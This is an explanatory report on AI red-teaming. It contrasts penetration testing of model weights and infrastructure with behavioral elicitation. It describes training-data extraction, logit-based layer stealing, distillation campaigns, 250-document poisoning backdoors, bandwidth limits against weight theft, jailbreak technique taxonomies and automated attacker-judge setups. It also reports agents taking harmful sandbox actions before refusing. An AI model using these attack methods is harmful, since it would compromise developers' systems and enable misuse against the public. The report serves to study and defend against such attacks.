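# Security Penetration Testing and Behavioral Elicitation in the Red-Teaming of Frontier AI Models

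## How two kinds of testing came to share one name

Red-teaming is authorized testing in which people or programs play the adversary to find how a system fails. It began in the military and spread to computer security before AI companies adopted it. For frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day, the term now covers two jobs that look quite different in practice.

Suppose a developer hires two testers to red-team the same unreleased model. The first sends an engineer a fake login page, collects a password, and uses it to move through the company's network and try to copy the files that hold the model. The second chats with the model, posing as a novelist researching a thriller and then as a safety inspector, and keeps rewording the request until the model explains how to make a nerve agent or time runs out. Both testers will report that they red-teamed the model,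 which is correct by current usage.

### What there is to attack

A language model consists mostly of *weights*, a very large collection of numbers that the developer sets by training. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, a 2023 safety document on its GPT-4 model, describes the usual sequence. The developer trains the model to predict the next word in a large body of Internet text, then adjusts it to produce outputs that human reviewers prefer. The text and the reviewers' judgments are the *training data*. A thief would want the finished weights because anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's controls.

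Ordinary users have no direct access to the weights. They send a *prompt*, the text or other material they want the model to respond to, and the developer's servers return an output. People usually do this in a chat window, while programs use an *API* (application programming interface), a channel through which one piece of software sends requests to another. The developer adds *safeguards* against misuse: training that makes the model refuse certain requests, classifiers that screen text for forbidden content, monitoring, and account controls.

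*Security-style testing* follows cybersecurity practice and targets the developer's weights, data, training pipeline and infrastructure. Testers try several kinds of attack, including theft, poisoning and extraction. In *poisoning*, an attacker corrupts the training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wishes. This can create a *backdoor*, hidden behavior that appears only when the prompt contains a chosen trigger, such as an odd phrase. *Extraction* means recovering training data or model parameters by querying the model.

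The tester in the chat window is doing *behavioral elicitation*, which means trying, through inputs, to make the model produce output or actions that its developer forbids. An input that gets past the safeguards is a *jailbreak*. Capability elicitation, a related activity, means testing a model to learn what it can do. CSET's *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming* (2025) criticizes the frequent use of "capability elicitation" and "red-teaming" as interchangeable terms. The two should not be treated as the same, because a model can refuse to discuss something it knows nothing about. If a model knows no chemistry, its refusal to discuss nerve agents protects nobody, and a jailbreak would not produce any dangerous information about them.

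Security-style testing and behavioral elicitation differ in their target, and usually also in their *threat model*, a statement of who attacks, what they want, what access and resources they have, and what harm follows. Both can be done with prompts. Someone extracting training data from a model may use nothing else, just as a jailbreaker does. *Prompt injection* is harder to classify. An attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as an email, and so makes the model act against its own user.

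### From war games to chatbots

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the color red to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussia and red ones for the enemy. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) dates the phrase itself, placing the US military's formal use of "red team" in the 1960s, when planners were modeling how the Soviet Union would behave.

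By the 1970s, before computer security adopted the term "red team", government-sponsored "tiger teams" were breaking into shared computers to show how weak the machines' defenses were. In the 1980s, according to Majumdar and colleagues, the US National Security Agency set up red teams to assess classified systems by simulating attackers.

Security people distinguish a red team from a *penetration test*. A penetration test is an authorized simulated attack on a computer system, with an agreed scope, to find exploitable weaknesses. A security control from the US standards agency NIST, reprinted by the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, says such tests are done within set limits on time, resources and skills. A written agreement, the *rules of engagement*, fixes what the testers may attack, how, and what they must report. A red team also works under rules, but its scope is wider. *Red-Teaming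 in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025) says that it examines an organization's people and procedures along with its technology. One practitioner interviewed for the paper described the job this way: "It was to tell you that you needed to have a risk assessment." So the tester going after the weights might be running a narrow penetration test of one server, or might be finding out whether anyone at the company notices an intruder on the network.

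Singh and colleagues find a second origin of AI red-teaming that, unlike the first, explains why a red team would look for hate speech. In the 2010s social media companies struggled with harassment and disinformation, harms that required no break-in, and came to rely on users to flag bad posts. Generative AI made the problem more awkward because the company's own product now produced the offending text. When Microsoft formed an AI red team in 2018, its remit included offensive and false content as well as security holes.

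By 2022, testing outputs had become common at the big developers. In February, Google DeepMind used one language model to generate test cases that exposed another's bad behavior. In April, OpenAI reported that outside experts had probed its image generator, DALL·E 2, for bias, disinformation and explicit content. In August, Anthropic released a dataset of attacks by crowdworkers, which Feffer and colleagues count at 38,961. Anthropic had let the crowdworkers decide for themselves what counted as harmful. All three companies were looking for bad outputs, and they called the work red-teaming or something close to it.

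### The 2023 contest

The two meanings came together in August 2023 at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas, where AI Village, SeedAI and Humane Intelligence ran a public contest called the Generative Red Team Challenge. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (Mislove, 2023) recounts that the White House announced the contest in advance and gave technical advice on its design. Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI each provided a language model. TechRepublic's *DEF CON Generative AI Hacking Challenge Explored Cutting Edge of Security Vulnerabilities* reports that 2,244 people took 50-minute slots, each with a model drawn at random, and sent 164,208 messages in total.

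Contestants earned points by using ordinary sentences to get a model to misbehave in specified ways. They might try to make it confidently give a wrong answer to a math problem, explain how to stalk someone, or reveal a (fake) credit card number. One student told NPR, in a report carried by Michigan Public (2023), that the task was to find harmful information and misinformation, which is "done through language, not through code."

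ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses* counted 2,702 submissions and reported that the models were fairly hard to trick into breaking their own rules but very easy to lead into saying false things. The organizers' report, excerpted in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), adds that the most successful strategies were hard to tell apart from normal prompting. Asking for a story worked, and so did asserting something false in an authoritative tone, which plenty of people do to chatbots without meaning to attack them.

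These results don't rank the eight models, because some developers entered research models with little safety training while others entered whole products with extra layers of filtering. They also give little evidence of what a determined attacker could do, since fifty minutes is a short time for an attack. Feffer and colleagues observe that crowds working under a time limit tend to pursue whatever is easy to produce, so the harder risks may go untested.

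### The objection

That autumn, an essay from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) argued that the contest, and the publicity around models like GPT-4, had narrowed the term "AI red-teaming" to mean prompting. In cybersecurity, a red team tries to break into something the way a real attacker would. CSET, citing other experts, argued that prompting a chatbot into rudeness is closer to boundary or stress testing. Engineers run those tests by feeding a system extreme or unusual inputs to see what fails, which is useful even if nobody means the system harm.

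CSET cared about the label because the narrow meaning left out hackers stealing a model or copying data that the model can reach through a plug-in. It also left out poisoned data, backdoors, and every AI system that doesn't take written prompts. A regulator who required "red-teaming" might therefore get a model that had been tested with thousands of prompts but ran on servers that nobody had tried to break into. CSET proposed widening the definition to cover both kinds of testing, which is close to the later argument for merging them into one discipline.

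Khlaaf (2023) had made the same complaint a few months earlier. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, written for the security firm Trail of Bits in March 2023, said that a cybersecurity red team tests whether an organization can detect and respond to a staged attack, whereas AI developers were using the term for probing a model for harmful outputs. Khlaaf also preferred the name boundary or stress testing, and warned that borrowed security vocabulary could give "a false sense of assurance." In a footnote to its GPT-4 document, OpenAI says that it was working toward clearer terminology, partly to avoid false assurances, but keeps "red team" for simplicity.

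The stress-testing comparison suits the contest's math problem, where the failure is an error that any user might run into, much better than it suits the nerve agent. The person asking about a nerve agent may really want one and, unlike the load in a bridge test, will read each refusal and try something else. Singh and colleagues point to an ambiguity that helps explain the confusion. Practitioners sometimes use "attack" and "adversarial" only for malicious acts, and at other times for any testing under extreme conditions.

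### Safety and security

An older distinction underlies the dispute over the name. Information security protects three properties of a system. *Confidentiality* means that only authorized people can read what the system holds, and stealing weights or leaking training data violates it. *Integrity* means that nobody has altered the system or its data without permission, and poisoning violates it. *Availability* means that the system works when its users need it, and flooding an API with requests until it stops answering violates it.

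On a strict reading, the nerve-agent recipe violates none of the three, because the weights are still secret, the data are unaltered, and the service is still running. The harm falls on people outside the system. Khlaaf distinguishes safety from security by the direction of the harm. Safety means preventing a system from harming its environment, while security means preventing the environment, often a hostile part of it, from harming the system.

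CSET defines the terms slightly differently, with AI safety as reducing harm from misuse or malfunction and AI security as defending systems against malicious actors. These definitions are more common in discussions of AI, but they overlap because the people who misuse a model are often malicious actors. Khlaaf's version fits the nerve agent case better, though neither version fully separates safety from security. The fake credit card number at DEF CON was a secret, so a contestant who got the model to reveal it had breached confidentiality through conversation alone. A backdoor that makes a model give dangerous medical advice would be an attack on integrity that harms patients. Khlaaf allows for such cases and suggests treating security threats as one kind of hazard within a larger safety assessment.

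### What became of the word

The broad usage soon reached government. OpenAI's GPT-4 document had quoted a general definition of red-teaming that involved adopting "an attacker's mindset and methods." President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023, defined "AI red-teaming" in very similar terms, which Feffer and colleagues quote in full. But the order's definition referred to "adversarial methods" instead of an attacker's, and its examples of what to look for began with "harmful or discriminatory outputs." It mentioned misuse but not theft or poisoning. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, but Majumdar and colleagues still closely paraphrased its wording as the working definition that year.

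Feffer and colleagues also compared six red-teaming exercises, five by AI companies and one at DEF CON, and found no agreement on scope, structure or what counted as success. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) reports that when its researchers returned to DEF CON a year after the contest, nearly everyone they spoke to about AI red-teaming meant prompting a language model. Attendees with a security background still took "red-teaming" to mean breaking into networks. CSET now described two distinct types of testing that need different environments and expertise, and said neither can replace the other. A cybersecurity practitioner told Singh and colleagues that when AI teams test for things like fairness and call it red-teaming, the security community "gets really salty."

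The shared name would do little harm if the two jobs rested on the same assumptions, which can be checked. One question is whether defending against someone who wants to steal a model's weights takes a different threat model from defending against someone who wants its help making a nerve agent. Another is whether the two jobs need different skills or one team could do both. A third is what testers should do with their findings. Security researchers generally practice *coordinated vulnerability disclosure*, in which they report a flaw privately to those who can fix it and publish after an agreed period, but it isn't obvious that a jailbreak calls for the same treatment. The last question is who does each job at the main laboratories.

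## Security-style testing: extraction, poisoning, backdoors and weight theft

Security penetration testing is older than behavioral elicitation and easier to describe, because testers have had decades to standardize it. An engagement goes through roughly the same stages at an AI laboratory as at a bank, but the laboratory has different assets that an attacker might want to steal or corrupt.

### The stages of an engagement

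An engagement starts with a written agreement between the client and the testers on the scope and the rules of engagement. Without it, the testers would be committing a crime. An AI developer might include its training cluster, the storage that holds its weights and its employees' accounts, and exclude the servers that answer paying customers. The two sides also agree on how much the testers will know in advance. In a black-box test they get little more than the company's name, while in a white-box test they get network diagrams, documentation and perhaps source code. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) advises teams to estimate at this stage what each AI asset is worth to the organization and how likely an attacker is to exploit it. These assets include the weights, training data, training methods, model architectures, and the pipelines that train and run the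 model.

The next step is reconnaissance, in which the testers collect whatever an outsider could learn, such as staff names, forgotten servers, and published code that still contains a password. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on criminals and spies who used the company's Claude models, describes a French-speaking operator who downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys developers had left in them. A tester runs the same kind of search for one client, with permission, and then scans the client's network to see which machines respond and what software they run.

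The testers now look for weaknesses. They compare software versions against catalogs of known flaws, check for incorrect settings, and may feed a program random input until something breaks. They rank the possible flaws by how likely each is to be real and how much access it would give an intruder.

A single flaw rarely gives an attacker access to the final target, so exploitation usually happens in steps. The tester enters one machine, finds credentials there for another, and repeats the process. Anthropic describes a real intruder who went from one stolen developer token (a string of characters that works like a password) to full administrative control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. A tester who reaches the weights doesn't need to take them, because copying a dummy file of the same size out of the network is less risky and still shows that the weights could be stolen.

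Finally, the testers write a report that ranks their findings by severity and recommends repairs, and they often return to check that the repairs work. The report can also cover how the defenders behaved, which a list of technical flaws alone would not show. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) describes a test by CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency. The testers gained control of the domain, the system that manages accounts across a network, at both organizations. Security staff at one organization detected and contained the initial intrusion, while the other detected nothing.

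Stealing weights usually takes this whole sequence, but anyone with a customer account can attempt extraction, and poisoning may require only the ability to publish a web page.

### Extracting training data

A training set can contain personal details, copyrighted books and other text that the developer has no right or wish to publish. Models memorize some of it, meaning that the right prompt makes them reproduce a passage word for word. To extract these passages, an attacker needs a way to send prompts and a way to tell memorized text from invented text.

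Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, addressed the second problem by assembling nine terabytes of Internet text from public datasets and searching it for ChatGPT's output, because OpenAI had not published the model's training set. They counted a match only if at least 50 consecutive tokens (words or pieces of words) were identical. They based this threshold on a comparison of newly written news articles with an older dataset, which found no overlap longer than 25 tokens apart from quotations. They doubled that number to be safe.

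With a version of the prompts that had worked on other models, only 0.02 percent of the tokens ChatGPT produced fell inside such matches, compared with 0.85 percent for a related OpenAI model without the conversational training. The researchers then asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. After a few hundred repetitions, it often stopped and produced unrelated text, some of it copied from the training data. Queries costing $200 yielded more than 10,000 distinct memorized passages, the longest over 4,000 characters. Memorized personal information appeared in 16.9 percent of the outputs the researchers checked for it.

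The researchers suspect that the repeated word acts like the marker that separates documents during training. A model learns to ignore whatever came before that marker. They found that in LLaMA, an open model from Meta, the internal signals for a word repeated many times came to resemble those for the start of a text. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove that the same thing happened inside ChatGPT.

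The most useful result for testers came from a follow-up in which Nasr and colleagues gave ChatGPT the real beginnings of the 1,000 longest passages it had revealed. It completed only 3.5 percent of them, while the related model without conversational training completed 75 percent. A privacy tester who tried only this obvious method on ChatGPT would have found almost nothing, because conversational training had hidden the memorized text without removing it. Developers can avoid this mistake by testing the underlying model before they turn it into a chatbot, but outsiders usually cannot test that model.

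The repeated-word trick worked only on that one model, and the researchers published it after giving OpenAI 90 days to respond, but the weakness behind it has lasted longer. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports attempts to recover whole books from four commercial models in August and September 2025. The researchers supplied the opening words of a book, asked for an exact continuation, and kept asking for more if that worked. They measured how much of the book came back in long, nearly verbatim runs. For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, the best results were 95.8 percent from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8 percent from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3 percent from Grok 3 and 4 percent from GPT-4.1.

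Those percentages come from favorable cases. The researchers mostly chose books that an open model had memorized heavily, and most of their experiments recovered 10 percent of a book or less. They also used different settings for each model, so the percentages can't be used to rank the models. Gemini and Grok continued the text when asked, but Claude and GPT-4.1 refused until the researchers jailbroke them with random misspellings and changes of case. This took 258 variations for Claude and 5,179 for GPT-4.1. Here the researchers used a jailbreak, the characteristic tool of behavioral elicitation, to extract the developer's data.

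None of the defenses is complete. Developers train models to refuse such requests and filter their outputs, but Ahmed and colleagues got past both. Developers can also delete repeated passages from the training set, since models are more likely to memorize text they see many times. Nasr and colleagues compared versions of one open model trained with and without this cleaning. The estimated total of recoverable text was only slightly lower for the version trained on cleaned data, and that version produced memorized text a little more often. Nasr and colleagues attribute this to cleaning that was too coarse to catch many of the repeats.

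### Extracting part of the model

An attacker might instead want the model's parameters. Nobody expects to recover billions of them through an API, but *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka et al., 2024) showed, using only linear algebra, that an attacker can recover one layer this way.

By its last step, a language model has condensed the text so far into a list of *d* numbers called the hidden state, *g*. The number *d* is the model's width. To choose the next token, the model needs a score for each of the *v* tokens in its vocabulary, which it gets by multiplying the hidden state by a matrix *W* with *v* rows and *d* columns:

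*z* = *Wg*

The vocabulary is much larger than the width. One version of LLaMA, for instance, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a width of 4,096. Every list of scores *z* is a weighted sum of the *d* columns of *W*, so the scores have far less freedom than their number suggests. Suppose the attacker sends *n* prompts and sets the resulting score lists side by side as the columns of a matrix *Q*. If *H* is the matrix of the corresponding hidden states, then

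*Q* = *WH*, and so rank(*Q*) ≤ *d*.

The rank of a matrix is the number of linearly independent columns it has, and a product can't have a higher rank than either of its factors. *W* has *d* columns, so its rank is at most *d*. As the attacker sends more varied prompts, the rank of *Q* rises until it reaches *d* and then stops, which reveals the width.

A small example shows how this works. Suppose the vocabulary has four tokens, the width is two, and the columns of *W* are (1, 0, 2, 1) and (0, 1, 1, 3). The hidden states (1, 1), (2, 1) and (1, 3) produce the scores (1, 1, 3, 4), (2, 1, 5, 5) and (1, 3, 5, 10). The attacker sees only these three lists of scores. The third list equals five times the first minus twice the second. Every further list will also be a combination of the first two, with other multipliers, so the attacker can infer that the width is two.

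Real scores carry rounding errors, so no list is an exact combination of others. Carlini and colleagues therefore used the singular value decomposition, a standard method that measures how far the data spread in each independent direction. On an open model of width 2,048, the spread dropped sharply at almost exactly the 2,048th direction. Their estimates were within one of the true width for five of six open models. The exception was GPT-2 Small, which has a width of 768 but effectively uses only 757 dimensions.

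The same calculation recovers *W* itself, up to multiplication by an invertible *d* × *d* matrix *A*. No attacker can remove this ambiguity, because for any such *A*, a model with final layer *WA* and hidden state *A*⁻¹*g* produces exactly the same scores as *A* and *A*⁻¹ cancel.

Commercial APIs did not return full lists of scores. OpenAI's API returned log-probabilities, which are rescaled scores, for only the five most likely tokens. It also let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens, which is useful for legitimate tasks such as restricting a model to a fixed set of answers. The researchers rebuilt the full lists by raising different tokens into the top five and then subtracting the known adjustment. With OpenAI's permission, they extracted the final layers of two older models, ada and babbage, for about $4 and $12. For two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, they recovered only the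 width, for $200 and $800, and estimated that extracting the full layer would cost ten times as much. OpenAI confirmed that the widths were correct.

In the LLaMA example, *W* has 32,000 × 4,096 entries, or about 131 million, which is roughly 2 percent of a model with seven billion parameters. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for the stolen layer and no obvious way to reach the next one. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (Khilar, 2026) offers a reason why the next layer is hard to reach. In a toy network, Khilar changed 1,792 of the 2,048 parameters in one matrix below the last layer without altering the outputs by more than rounding error. If different networks give identical outputs, an attacker can't determine which one is behind the API, however many queries they make. Although Khilar tested only a toy network, the result suggests that weights are fairly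 safe from this kind of extraction and that an attacker who wants all of them will have to break into the systems that store them.

Google and OpenAI both changed their APIs in response. Carlini and colleagues suggested replacing score adjustments with a list of banned tokens, or refusing any request that combines adjustments with log-probabilities, since the attack is ten times cheaper with both. They also considered adding random noise to the scores, which would make the scores somewhat less useful to customers. In Khilar's toy model, the error in the recovered *W* grew in proportion to the noise, but the width remained readable at every noise level tried, so noise would protect the layer better than the architecture. The attack gives testers a reason to examine API features in combination, because each of these looked harmless by itself.

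### Copying abilities through the API

A thief can copy a model exactly by stealing its parameters, or get similar performance through *distillation*, which means training a weaker model on a stronger one's outputs. Companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper ones, but distilling a competitor's model without permission usually breaks the terms of service.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of running distillation attacks on Claude. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million of them, Moonshot AI for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies used resellers that spread requests over large networks of accounts and replaced banned accounts. When Anthropic released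 a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

OpenAI made a similar accusation in a February 2026 memo to a US House committee, according to Mahmood's written testimony to the same committee. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI issued an advisory accusing Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, as well as the three companies Anthropic had accused, of copying from models including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. According to the agencies, Moonshot AI trained its Kimi-K3 model partly on data from Claude Fable 5.

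The accusers are American companies and agencies with an interest in the outcome, though Anthropic gives some of its evidence, including request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It is harder to tell how much the copying achieved. The advisory calls distillation the core of these companies' development strategy, but EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures don't measure distillation's role in China's wider AI sector. Counts of exchanges show how heavily a company queried a model but give little indication of how much its own model improved.

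Distillation yields neither weights nor training data, so it is not extraction in the strict sense. It is also hard to penetration-test, because each request may be an ordinary question that the API is supposed to answer. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking for expert data analysis, which looks suspicious only when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Companies therefore rely mostly on detection. The agencies advise them to look for new accounts that immediately run at maximum usage, share their findings with one another, and subtly alter their answers when they suspect copying. A red team could test the detection by running a small coordinated campaign and measuring how long it takes to be caught.

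### Poisoning and backdoors

An attacker can poison a model by planting material in its training data. Developers collect much of their training text from the public web, where anyone can publish. To create a backdoor, an attacker can publish documents that pair a trigger phrase with the desired behavior and wait for a developer to collect them. An attacker could also infiltrate the outside contractors who sell training examples to developers, but researchers know less about how practical that would be.

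Earlier studies assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1 percent. That was reassuring because larger models train on more text, so attackers would need more poisoned text to affect them. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, 0.1 percent is 260 million poisoned tokens. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then gibberish, to teach the model to produce gibberish whenever it encountered the trigger.

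At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to implant the backdoor, but 100 were not. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this made no difference to the result. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016 percent of the largest training set, about 600 times less than previously assumed necessary. Without the trigger, the models produced normal text.

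The researchers chose gibberish output, a nuisance at worst, because they could measure it without further training. They then tested a behavior closer to what an attacker might want. They fine-tuned an existing Llama model (trained it further on a smaller set of examples) to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples again determined success, even when the researchers increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. They found the same pattern in GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's service.

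The results from Souly and colleagues undermine the idea that size alone protects a model, since a bigger training set offers more places to insert a poisoned document while the number needed stays about the same. They did not show that anyone could backdoor a commercial chatbot this way. They did not test whether a backdoor planted during initial training survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and they call earlier findings on this inconclusive. In one of their experiments, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. Frontier models are also much larger than 13 billion parameters.

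Ordinary testing is a poor defense against backdoors, because a backdoored model behaves well until someone uses a trigger that the tester doesn't know. Anthropic researchers reported in 2024 that a simple classifier reading a model's internal signals could tell when deliberately backdoored test models were about to misbehave, but it helps only once the trigger has appeared. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), by a Microsoft team, describes a scanner that needs no prior knowledge of the trigger. Backdoored models tend to memorize the poisoned examples, so techniques for extracting training data can make them leak fragments of the trigger. The scanner then checks which fragments change the model's internal signals in a way characteristic of a backdoor. This requires access to the weights, so a developer can run the scanner but a customer can't.

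A security tester can also test how a developer collects and filters training data, without having to train a model. The tester could publish harmless, marked documents where the developer's collection software will find them, then check whether they get through the filters into the training set.

### Weight theft

Model weights are files, so stealing them is ordinary data theft, though the data is unusually valuable. The thief needs access to a machine that stores or runs the model and a way to move the files out. The defenses are the same as for any valuable file, and include keeping few copies, limiting who can reach them, and monitoring access attempts. Thefts of other data show that large file size alone is no obstacle. Anthropic describes intruders, suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters, who took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider. It also says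 that breaking into another company and stealing its data in bulk took only hours.

How much protection model weights need depends on who might try to steal them. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), from the US research institute RAND Corporation, defines five security levels by the strongest attacker that a developer's defenses could probably stop.

| Level | Attacker the defenses can probably stop |
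| --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a modest or untargeted effort |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking organizations |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

RAND's attackers range from an amateur working alone for a few days with up to $1,000 to a top-priority state operation with roughly a thousand specialists and up to $1 billion. The levels make a vague claim such as "our weights are secure" testable, since a client can ask a red team to imitate a particular kind of attacker. But if a small firm fails to reach the weights in three weeks, that is some evidence that the developer meets SL2 and very little that it meets SL5. RAND thought developers could not yet achieve SL5 and would need years and government help to do so.

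Because model weights are so large, a developer can slow their theft by limiting outgoing bandwidth, the rate at which data may leave the systems that hold them. Anthropic announced in 2025 that it had begun to do this. If the weights fill one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, copying them out takes about 22 hours at 100 megabits per second and about 93 days at 1 megabit per second. A tight limit on text output need not disrupt customers' use of the model, since 1 megabit per second is enough for some 20,000 English words every second.

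A thief can get around this limit. If the files store each weight in 16 bits, rounding it to 4 cuts the terabyte to a quarter and the 93 days to 23, though the model loses some quality. Using several exits at once would shorten the wait further, and an insider who carries out a disk avoids the network altogether. Most importantly, the limit only delays a theft, which helps little unless someone is watching. A slow leak might well go unnoticed for 93 days at an organization like the one that noticed nothing while CISA's testers took over its network. A red team can test this by sending a dummy file of the right size through the limited connection and timing how long it takes anyone to stop it.

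## Behavioral elicitation: testing what a model can be made to do

Success can be harder to judge in behavioral elicitation than in penetration testing. Testers who get a dummy file out of a developer's network have clearly succeeded, but a model may refuse and then give half the recipe it was asked for anyway, or give all of it with one quantity wrong. Testers therefore have to decide what counts as a violation before they send their first prompt, and published results differ partly because testers define violations differently.

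### From a written rule to a retest

Scale AI tests models for developers and governments. According to *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026), its testers first list the abilities an attacker might want from the model and write scoring rules. Scoring by topic doesn't work, because a model can explain ransomware without supplying any. In its own cyber-misuse test, Scale AI counted a response as a violation if it was offensive in purpose and specific enough to act on. The rules may also need to cover users who mean no harm. For example, a wrong answer could be dangerous for someone who asks for the right dose of a drug (Anthropic, *Building strong safety evaluations*, 2026).

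The testers then choose harm areas and write requests for each. Many requests sound alarming only because the person states a motive, and would be ordinary questions without it. To address this problem, Timm, Struppek and colleagues at the research nonprofit FAR.AI prepared two sets of 180 requests for *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). One set states the harmful aim openly, while the other mentions no aim but asks for technical details that have little legitimate use. Two outside specialists reviewed each request in the second set. They agreed less about chemistry and explosives, where industry and teaching rely on much of the same knowledge.

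Testers then write attacks by hand, adapt published ones, or generate them with a program. A single-turn attack is one message. In a multi-turn attack, the tester can build on the model's answers, for example by asking for more detail or by splitting a forbidden task into harmless-looking parts. Scale AI's graders score each conversation as a whole because partial answers may add up to a working tool.

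When a model can run programs, testers have to check what it did as well as what it wrote. Arena, a company that ranks AI models, gave 735 dangerous requests to 15 open-weight models (ones whose weights anyone can download) in a sandbox with no Internet connection. In 29.5 percent of cases, a model refused only after taking an action, according to 凤凰网科技's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results.

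Graders then rate how serious each violation is. At Scale AI, they score the request before reading the response, because a dangerous answer makes an innocent question look malicious. They score the response by what the user would still have to supply to cause harm. The two scores together determine the severity. Scale AI may rate a working scanner as a medium finding if the user asked for it to check their own code, but rates it as critical if the user named a target.

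After the developer tries to fix the problem, perhaps with more refusal training or a new classifier, the testers attack again. Repeating the old prompts word for word is a weak test, because developers often block the exact wording of attacks already in circulation. Timm and colleagues recommend turning every successful jailbreak into a template that testers can vary. Testers also have to recheck areas that the fix was not meant to affect. When FAR.AI compared two versions of xAI's Grok, none of the ten biological jailbreaks that an expert had found in the older version worked on the newer one, but the newer version was about as vulnerable as before, or more so, in the other four harm areas.

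### How jailbreaks work

Most jailbreaks exploit one of two weaknesses in model training. The first is that developers train a model both to be helpful and to refuse certain requests, so an attacker can construct a task in which refusing looks like failing to help. The second is that refusal training can't cover every form a request might take. A model may read a rare language or an unusual encoding well enough to answer, yet have seen few examples of refusals in it.

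FAR.AI collected 67 attack techniques, mostly from research papers, code repositories and online forums. Twenty-three can carry a harmful request by themselves, for instance by placing it in a story or in a document that the model has to complete. Another 21 add pressure, such as a false claim of authority, an invented persona, or fake earlier messages in which the model has already complied. Seventeen disguise the request by encoding it or turning it into an image, and the remaining six are standard messages to send after the model's first reply. An attacker can combine these techniques in more than 100 million ways, even with only one disguise at a time.

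All of these attacks are static, meaning the attacker decides on the wording in advance. In a dynamic attack, the attacker sends a prompt, examines the result, and revises the prompt repeatedly until something works. Timm and colleagues left out dynamic attacks because running so many searches against live models would have cost too much, though they note that such attacks can be particularly effective against the best-defended models.

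### Models that attack and models that judge

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt et al., 2022) reports the results of attacks by Anthropic's crowdworkers on models of several sizes. Models trained on human feedback became harder to attack as they got larger, while the other kinds of model showed no clear trend with size. Reviewers who reread a sample of the conversations often disagreed about whether an attack had worked.

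The crowdworkers' attacks have since become much less useful as a test. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Anthropic Red Team* consists of 995 prompts from those conversations, and the lab now classes it as saturated, meaning that it no longer distinguishes well between models.

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes Google DeepMind's automated test from the same year. One model wrote half a million questions, a chatbot answered them, and a classifier flagged about 18,000 of the answers as offensive. The researchers also trained attacking models by rewarding them for questions that drew offensive answers. One of these succeeded more than 40 percent of the time, but most of its questions were about being invisible. Because it repeatedly exploited one weakness, its success rate gave little idea of how many weaknesses the chatbot had.

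Automated red-teaming still has this three-part design. An *attacker* model writes a prompt, the *target* model answers it, and a *judge* model scores the answer. In a dynamic attack, the attacker also receives the score and uses it to improve the next prompt. The attacker and the judge must both handle dangerous material without refusing, which can be hard to arrange. FAR.AI used a jailbroken open-weight model to draft its requests, and chose other open-weight models to rate them because commercial ones frequently refused.

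The judge can inflate the success count by accepting a confident but useless answer, or lower it by missing a dangerous answer that begins with an apology. FAR.AI gave each answer three automated scores, for compliance, relevance, and how much of the expected harmful content it contained, and counted a success only if all three were high enough. The researchers then checked 600 answers by hand and found that the automated judge had wrongly flagged 2.3 percent of the harmless answers and missed 23.6 percent of the real successes.

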